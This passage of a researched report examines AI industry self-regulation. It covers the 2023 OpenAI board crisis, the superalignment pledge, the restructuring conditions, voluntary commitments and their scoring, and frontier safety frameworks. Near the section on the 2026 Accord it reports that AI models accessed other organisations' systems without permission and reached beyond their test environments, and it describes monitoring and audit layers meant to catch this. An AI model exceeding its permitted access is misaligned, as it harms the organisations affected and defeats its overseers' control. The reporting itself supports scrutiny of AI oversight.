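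A company could have created a stronger board by giving outsiders a veto over specified products, publishing their decisions, and letting someone other than its own managers decide whether to dismiss them. None of the companies here is known to have set up such a board to oversee its products. The record is therefore weak evidence against ethics boards in principle, but stronger evidence against the expectation that companies would voluntarily create boards strong enough to substitute for law.

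## What did the OpenAI board crisis of 2023 show?

The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had far more power than any of the corporate ethics boards. It legally controlled the company and had a duty to put the company's mission ahead of profit. On 17 November 2023 the directors used that power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. By 21 November he had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

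### A board with legal control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Training large models soon cost more than donors were likely to give, so in March 2019 it created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company because it limited investors' returns to a multiple of what they put in. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

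The non-profit controlled the for-profit business through OpenAI GP LLC, a managing company it wholly owned, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains. The non-profit's directors could therefore replace the chief executive without consulting investors. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its charter, a published statement of principles, came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

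Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, although it invested $1 billion in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School. The board would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's licences to the company's technology would then end.

By late 2023 the board was rather small for the job, because three directors had left that year and OpenAI had not replaced them. The remaining six were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. If Sutskever and the outsiders agreed, they had a majority.

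### 17 to 21 November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board removed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

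In three days, the board lost the support of two chief executives it had chosen. Murati soon tried to bring Altman back, according to Fortune (2023). On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account of the shake-up, reports that Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing.

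On Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. The same day, OpenAI employees published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. The signatories threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs to all of them. About 500 people had signed by the morning, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually did. Sutskever signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

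In the letter, employees also complained that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was a defensible reading of OpenAI's own documents, though it sounded outrageous to them. A duty that comes before profit might sometimes require the company to give up its business.

The two sides reached an agreement late on 21 November. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, became the third member. In messages to staff the following week, Altman and Taylor announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, and that Microsoft had been "ready to welcome all of us".

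Nobody needed to overturn the board's legal authority, because the directors could not run OpenAI without its staff. The staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's models. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many probably also thought the directors had made a terrible mistake, especially as the board had not explained its decision.

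A board has authority only over its own company. A statute restricting all frontier AI development would have applied at Microsoft too, so OpenAI's staff could not have escaped it by changing employers.

### Was the dispute about safety?

There is a good case that the crisis was about trust and process, and so shows little about AI safety. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust led to Altman's dismissal, which "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had hurried, without notifying important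 stakeholders or letting Altman respond to its concerns.

OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale separated trust from safety. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, made up the committee that oversaw the review. Their role does not make the findings wrong, and some favoured the old board, such as the finding that its public statement accurately gave its reasons.

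More evidence emerged in spring 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, had sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming that they had abandoned its charitable purpose. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported. Toner testified to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause, CBS News reported.

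Altman denied this. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and blamed some of the dispute on misunderstandings.

These witnesses mostly support WilmerHale's conclusion about the immediate cause. They talked about Altman's honesty, and rumours that a research breakthrough had frightened the directors have found little support since. But some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that Altman told the directors a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and that Toner found it had approved only one.

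Neither allegation shows that a model was dangerous. But outside directors cannot test models, so they depend on the chief executive to tell them which tests and reviews have taken place. If they cannot trust what he says, they cannot oversee safety. WilmerHale's distinction is reasonable as an account of why the directors acted that week, but the dispute was still relevant to safety.

On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the case ended before jurors could consider whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations or broken their promises. Musk said he would appeal. If he had won, the court might have unwound OpenAI's restructuring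 and removed Altman, but this was possible only because a rich former donor had been willing to pay for the case.

### Toner and McCauley against Taylor and Summers

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had joined the board believing OpenAI's unusual structure might let it govern itself, and that if any company could have done so while developing advanced AI, it was OpenAI. Their experience led them to conclude that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments should start building effective regulation. They also thought that Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff were bad signs.

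McCauley's later testimony fits this account. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she had been "cautiously optimistic" when she joined in 2018. Courthouse News reported that Toner thought safety had become less of a priority as the for-profit business grew, and that McCauley shared her concerns.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected the former directors' account, pointed to the WilmerHale review, and said that in months of close contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". They also cited the board's new safety and security committee.

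Both pairs had an interest in the dispute. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats and wanted to justify what they had done, while Taylor and Summers were defending the company they now oversaw, partly by citing a review they had supervised. Taylor and Summers's reply was mainly about whether Altman and OpenAI had behaved well, but Toner and McCauley's argument about incentives could be right even if Altman had been completely honest.

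There are good objections to treating the crisis as evidence that self-regulation fails. OpenAI is only one company, and its directors handled the dismissal badly. A more experienced board might have won, and this one might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had warned Microsoft, published examples of Altman's alleged lack of candor and had a willing successor ready. Profit also does not fully explain the board's defeat, because the employees' loyalty to Altman was not purely financial.

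I think this weakens the claim that self-governance must always fail more than it weakens the case for law.

Without a law, people would still depend on the skill of a few directors at each company, whom they did not choose and cannot remove.

### The superalignment pledge

A separate promise at OpenAI failed with less public attention. In July 2023 the company announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. This was an unusually good voluntary commitment because it specified an amount. Computing power is also what AI companies most want for their products, so keeping the promise would have left OpenAI with less for its own.

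Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". That month the magazine Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20 per cent and had repeatedly turned down requests for more.

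OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. It could also have argued that the pledge ran for four years and that most of the computing power was to come later. But the pledge included no yearly schedule or public accounting, so outsiders could not have known whether the company was on track to meet it, and they had no power to make the company provide the computing power.

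### The attorneys general

After the crisis, OpenAI's board tried, under pressure from investors, to give up most of the non-profit's control. According to The Fletcher School, the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would become debt unless it turned into a more conventional business. That December, OpenAI (2024) set out a plan under which the company would run itself and the non-profit would do charitable work in areas like health care and education.

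OpenAI is a Delaware non-profit with charitable assets in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". In May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI said that the non-profit would stay in control after all.

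The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the limits on investors' returns disappeared. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained several conditions on safety:

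- on safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests;
- the safety and security committee belongs to the Foundation, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it;
- the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year a second Foundation director had to be in the same position;
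- the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives these promises legal force. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, and pay for experts to help the state review it.

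Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, thought the result much better than the December plan but weaker than the old structure. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that almost the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation's directors would have to dismiss themselves to replace the company's board. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can also remove company directors, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which could tempt it to favour speed over caution.

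Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but its failure seems to support his point. The memorandum does not require the safety committee to publish its decisions, so the public may not learn whether the committee has overruled the executives.

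OpenAI has since strengthened the committee. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to meet the condition about a second separate director, about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano also advises the federal centre that evaluates AI models, but he must stay out of all the centre's model evaluations and any of its other work on OpenAI.

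The conditions come from general charity law and apply to one company, so they are not AI safety law as defined here. They are not self-regulation either, because public officials preserved part of the non-profit's control after OpenAI's own board had proposed to give it up. The officials could do this only because OpenAI had started as a charity, so they have no similar power over a developer that was always a business.

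### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, a rival developer that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, built a different safeguard. It announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before the crisis. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove one director at first and eventually a majority of the board. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but a board with a majority of directors it had elected could.

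The trust's early appointments to Anthropic's board included Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. But appointing directors whom the executives are happy to work with does little to test the trust's power. The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or made Anthropic give up something its executives wanted.

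Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' agreement if a large enough supermajority votes to. Anthropic described this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement, which is reasonable, since trustees can make mistakes too. But the trust then keeps its power only as long as enough shareholders tolerate it. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power, so trustees who confronted its executives could face pressure similar to what OpenAI's directors faced in 2023.

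## Did companies keep the safety promises they made to governments?

OpenAI had no obligation to tell anyone outside the company whether it kept its promise to give a fifth of its computing power to safety research. From July 2023, the leading AI developers also made safety promises to governments, which could at least ask whether the companies had kept them.

### What they promised

The earliest set went to the Biden White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies promised to:

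- have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect their model weights, the learned numbers that anyone who stole them could use to run the model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can do and how they tested them;
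- research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they intended to keep the White House commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so on paper the commitments were a temporary measure and not a replacement for binding law.

The British government obtained the next promises around its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Before the summit, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies at the government's request. At the summit, a slightly larger group of developers agreed to work with governments on testing new models before and after release. The agreement did not specify which models would be tested, how long before release, or how much access the testers would get.

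In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a 2025 paper, quotes the main terms. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. If they could not bring the risk back below the threshold, they would not develop or release the model. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but told Computer Weekly (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*) that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

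The most recent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

| Promise | Made to | Deadline | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | US government | None | Published reports and rewards for finding flaws, but very little about security or private information-sharing |
| Bletchley policies and testing, 2023 | British government | Policies before the summit; none for testing | Whether a policy exists; access only if the company or the testers disclose it |
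| Seoul commitments, 2024 | British and South Korean governments | Framework by 10 February 2025 | Whether a framework exists; only partly whether the company follows it |
| White House Accord, 2026 | US government | None in the text; officials later announced dates | Whether a company names an auditor, but not what the auditor finds unless someone publishes it |

### Scoring the White House commitments

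Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had met the indicator. Press reports, leaks and outside tests did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

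The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten averaged about 41.

The companies scored lowest of all eight commitments on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their abstract but 23 per cent in their detailed results, because they score Palantir, a data-analysis company, as zero in the first and credit it with all three measures in the second. The average is the lowest of the eight either way. This is a serious gap, because a thief with the weights could run the model without its developer's safeguards. But companies have a good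 reason not to describe their security in detail, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had disclosed each of the three measures, which suggests that the others could disclose more.

Anthropic's score shows how the method works:

| Commitment | Points | Reason for any lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | |
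| Information-sharing | 4 of 4 | |
| Model-weight security | 2 of 3 | Its policy described access controls but did not say they restricted access to the weights |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | |
| Identifying AI-generated media | 4 of 4 | |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | |
| Research on risks to society | 2 of 4 | No evidence found on privacy or on giving its trust and safety team more power |
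| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | No evidence found of support for such research, of broadly accessible training or of public education |

Anthropic's total is 24 out of 30, or 80 per cent. But it got its four points for AI-generated media by default, because it made no models that produced sound or images. Without those indicators it would have 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent. It earned another point by reporting child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, which American law already requires of many online services. Three of the six points it lost were for education and research projects that have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. A company with a higher score could therefore be more dangerous than one with a lower score.

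### What the scores leave out

The study measures what companies disclosed. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to disclose anything, so a company could keep most of its promises and still score badly. A company could also score well by publishing a good description of a practice it carried out poorly. The scores also depend heavily on how the researchers read the documents. Amazon scored zero for external red-teaming because the researchers found no evidence of any, but under another indicator they noted that Amazon reported using external red-teaming without giving the results.

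Companies judged their own compliance more generously than outside researchers did. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting, not as sharing anything extra with governments or competitors. Salesforce cited its rewards programme for finding security flaws but didn't say whether it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic did better on this point by keeping a web page that lists what it has done to meet each of its commitments.

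It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the companies that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments before it signed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies have reason to do that anyway because customers want to know what a product can do.

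The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers more than promises. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026. It used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, on the American scale from A (4 points) to F (0 points).

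| Company | Overall grade | Score | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Signed, framework published |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Signed, framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Signed, framework published |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Signed, framework published |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Signed, no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Not signed |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Signed, framework published |
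| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Not signed |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Signed, no framework |

Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, but it scored almost the same on the index as Z.ai and higher than xAI and Mistral, all three of which signed. Whether a company signed is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the index as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting alternative.

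The grades are not neutral measurements. The experts chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on superintelligence. A company can reasonably refuse to sign it and still keep all its promises to governments. The index is still useful for checking specific facts, such as which companies have published a framework.

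### The Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to judge because it was specific and had a date. Several companies met it at the last minute, with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publishing theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. Soon after the deadline, xAI had produced only a draft and Nvidia nothing, according to an early version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Both companies later published finished frameworks.

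By December 2025, METR listed 12 companies with published frameworks. Six signatories had none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight of the 20 signatories as having broken the promise, presumably including IBM and Samsung. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline. The governments that received the promise do not appear to have penalised either company.

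In February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original signatories had not fully met the commitment. It named xAI, Mistral and Meta, although Meta had published a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that vague wording often makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A company could therefore meet the deadline by publishing a framework that gives outsiders little to check.

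Still, the deadline probably had an effect. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, and so many others are unlikely to have finished theirs in the same fortnight by chance. This fits Wang and colleagues' advice that governments ask for precise promises and say what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

### Late and missing system cards

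Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already done safety tests and red-teaming, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published one about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that the card contained too little about safety testing. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments in an open letter. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

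Google could argue that it had kept to the wording of its promises, because neither set of commitments required a report on the day of release. But the public could use the model from the start, and calling it experimental did not make it less capable of causing harm. A report published three weeks later could not help outsiders object to a dangerous release before it happened. The tests may have been good, but people had to trust Google about that until the report came out.

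OpenAI had a better excuse in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said that it was not a frontier model. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, and OpenAI had already released more capable models than GPT-4.1. The White House changed the scope to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best for companies that signed in September. Even under that wording, OpenAI could have argued that GPT-4.1 was exempt. However, the company decides whether its product falls within the promise, and nobody reviews the decision.

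### Letting governments test models

The Bletchley agreement on testing led to a dispute within six months. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a separate tester in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

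These practical objections were reasonable, because testers need secure access and enough time, and a developer may keep changing a model until shortly before release. But the companies could have raised them at the summit, before accepting credit for the agreement. The agreement set no minimum level of access, so it is hard to say that any company broke it.

Governments did gain more access to AI models. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the American institute access to their models for risk assessments. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings. The August agreements are probably the most valuable result of the promises, because they let people outside the companies examine a model before the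 public could use it. However, the institutes could not stop a release. At the end of 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI, among the 16 White House signatories, earned Wang and colleagues' point for sharing non-public information with the government.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had done so, but according to the Future of Life Institute, it did not say which members had shared information or what kinds. This may be real progress, since competitors rarely tell each other their weaknesses, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

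In June 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to set up a voluntary process for examining frontier models before release. An earlier draft asked for access 90 days in advance, but the final order asked for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. That September, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Trump to publish the framework for these reviews and objected to a confidential process. Test results may need to stay secret if they describe how to carry out an attack, but there seems to be less reason to keep the rules of the process secret. Unless the rules are public, people cannot tell whether a company has given the government what it agreed to.

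### The 2026 Accord

The White House Accord followed several incidents in which AI models got out of control during tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not.

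Each signatory agreed to four layers of control. The company will monitor its models during training and use, including for signs that they are hacking into computer systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will also assess it. A committee of independent directors will receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

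The outside auditor and the board committee are the main additions to the earlier promises. The White House commitments had no system for monitoring whether companies kept them, which Wang and colleagues considered their central flaw. An auditor with proper access could examine security measures and internal tests that can't be studied from public documents. But the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The four layers also do not require a company to publish the auditor's findings or to hold back a model that fails. On holding back models, the Accord commits companies to less than the Seoul commitments did.

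Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, which comes close to officially endorsing self-regulation as a substitute for law. The text he signed is more cautious, saying that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

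Officials have since added deadlines. On 3 December 2026 they met all six companies, with SpaceX representing xAI, and announced that each would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are also due to announce by then how they will put their internal controls into practice. They agreed to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. These deadlines make compliance easier to check than it was under the 2023 White House commitments, but it is too early to say whether the companies will meet them.

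The companies may find it easier to hire auditors than to make commitments specific enough to audit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a 2025 paper on how outsiders could check a company's safety policy, warns that judging broad commitments directly leaves a lot open to interpretation. It describes an alternative: the company or a hired firm first turns the commitments into specific controls that a reviewer can test. Under the Accord, the signatories will meet to set their own standards, and each will work with its own auditor. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law requires listed companies to be audited, and regulators can punish auditors who approve false accounts.

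## Did companies' own safety frameworks restrain them?

When six companies signed the White House Accord, the leading developers among them already had detailed safety rules of their own. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These frameworks are the AI industry's most serious attempt at self-regulation, because the companies described in advance what circumstances would lead them to hold back a model. Those circumstances arose at OpenAI in 2026, a few weeks after its agents caused a serious accident that its framework did not prevent.

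### From threshold to decision

In a safety framework, a company promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will have certain protections in place before it goes further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other features the companies' policies share, such as conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and some form of oversight.

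OpenAI's process is the easiest to follow. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. It deals only with "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion.

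Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model counts as High if it would make an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it would open a new one. In cybersecurity, for example, a model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

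OpenAI then goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks experts to investigate further.
3. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report listing the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each and the evidence that the protection works.
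4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation.
5. OpenAI's executives accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's safety and security committee oversees their decision.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards should be.

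Anthropic's original policy similarly defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It uses early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a threshold, and then requires a "safety case", a written argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

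At all three companies, executives, employees or directors make the decision. Outsiders mostly see what the company chooses to publish. OpenAI promises to report its tests and reasoning for major releases, but it may redact these reports. It brings in outside testers only when it thinks a release warrants them and good ones are available. Its employees can ask for a summary of the results and report violations. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can also halt a release, but it does not have to tell the public what it decides.

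### How the rules changed

In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to weaken its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that in that case "we may adjust our requirements". It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much its own caution could achieve. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism.

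To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, announce any adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

These conditions offer some protection, but they would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 40 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 50 per cent and still be more protective than its rival. It might also conclude that overall risk had hardly changed, because anyone with bad intentions could already use the other model. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could set the standard for them all. OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause.

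OpenAI's 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the abilities its framework covers. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would deal with political manipulation through its other policies. OpenAI may well have been right, but the change shows that a company that writes its own framework can also decide which dangers it covers.

Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dropped a pledge to pause. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer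 pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new version. The thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a longer study in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

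Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

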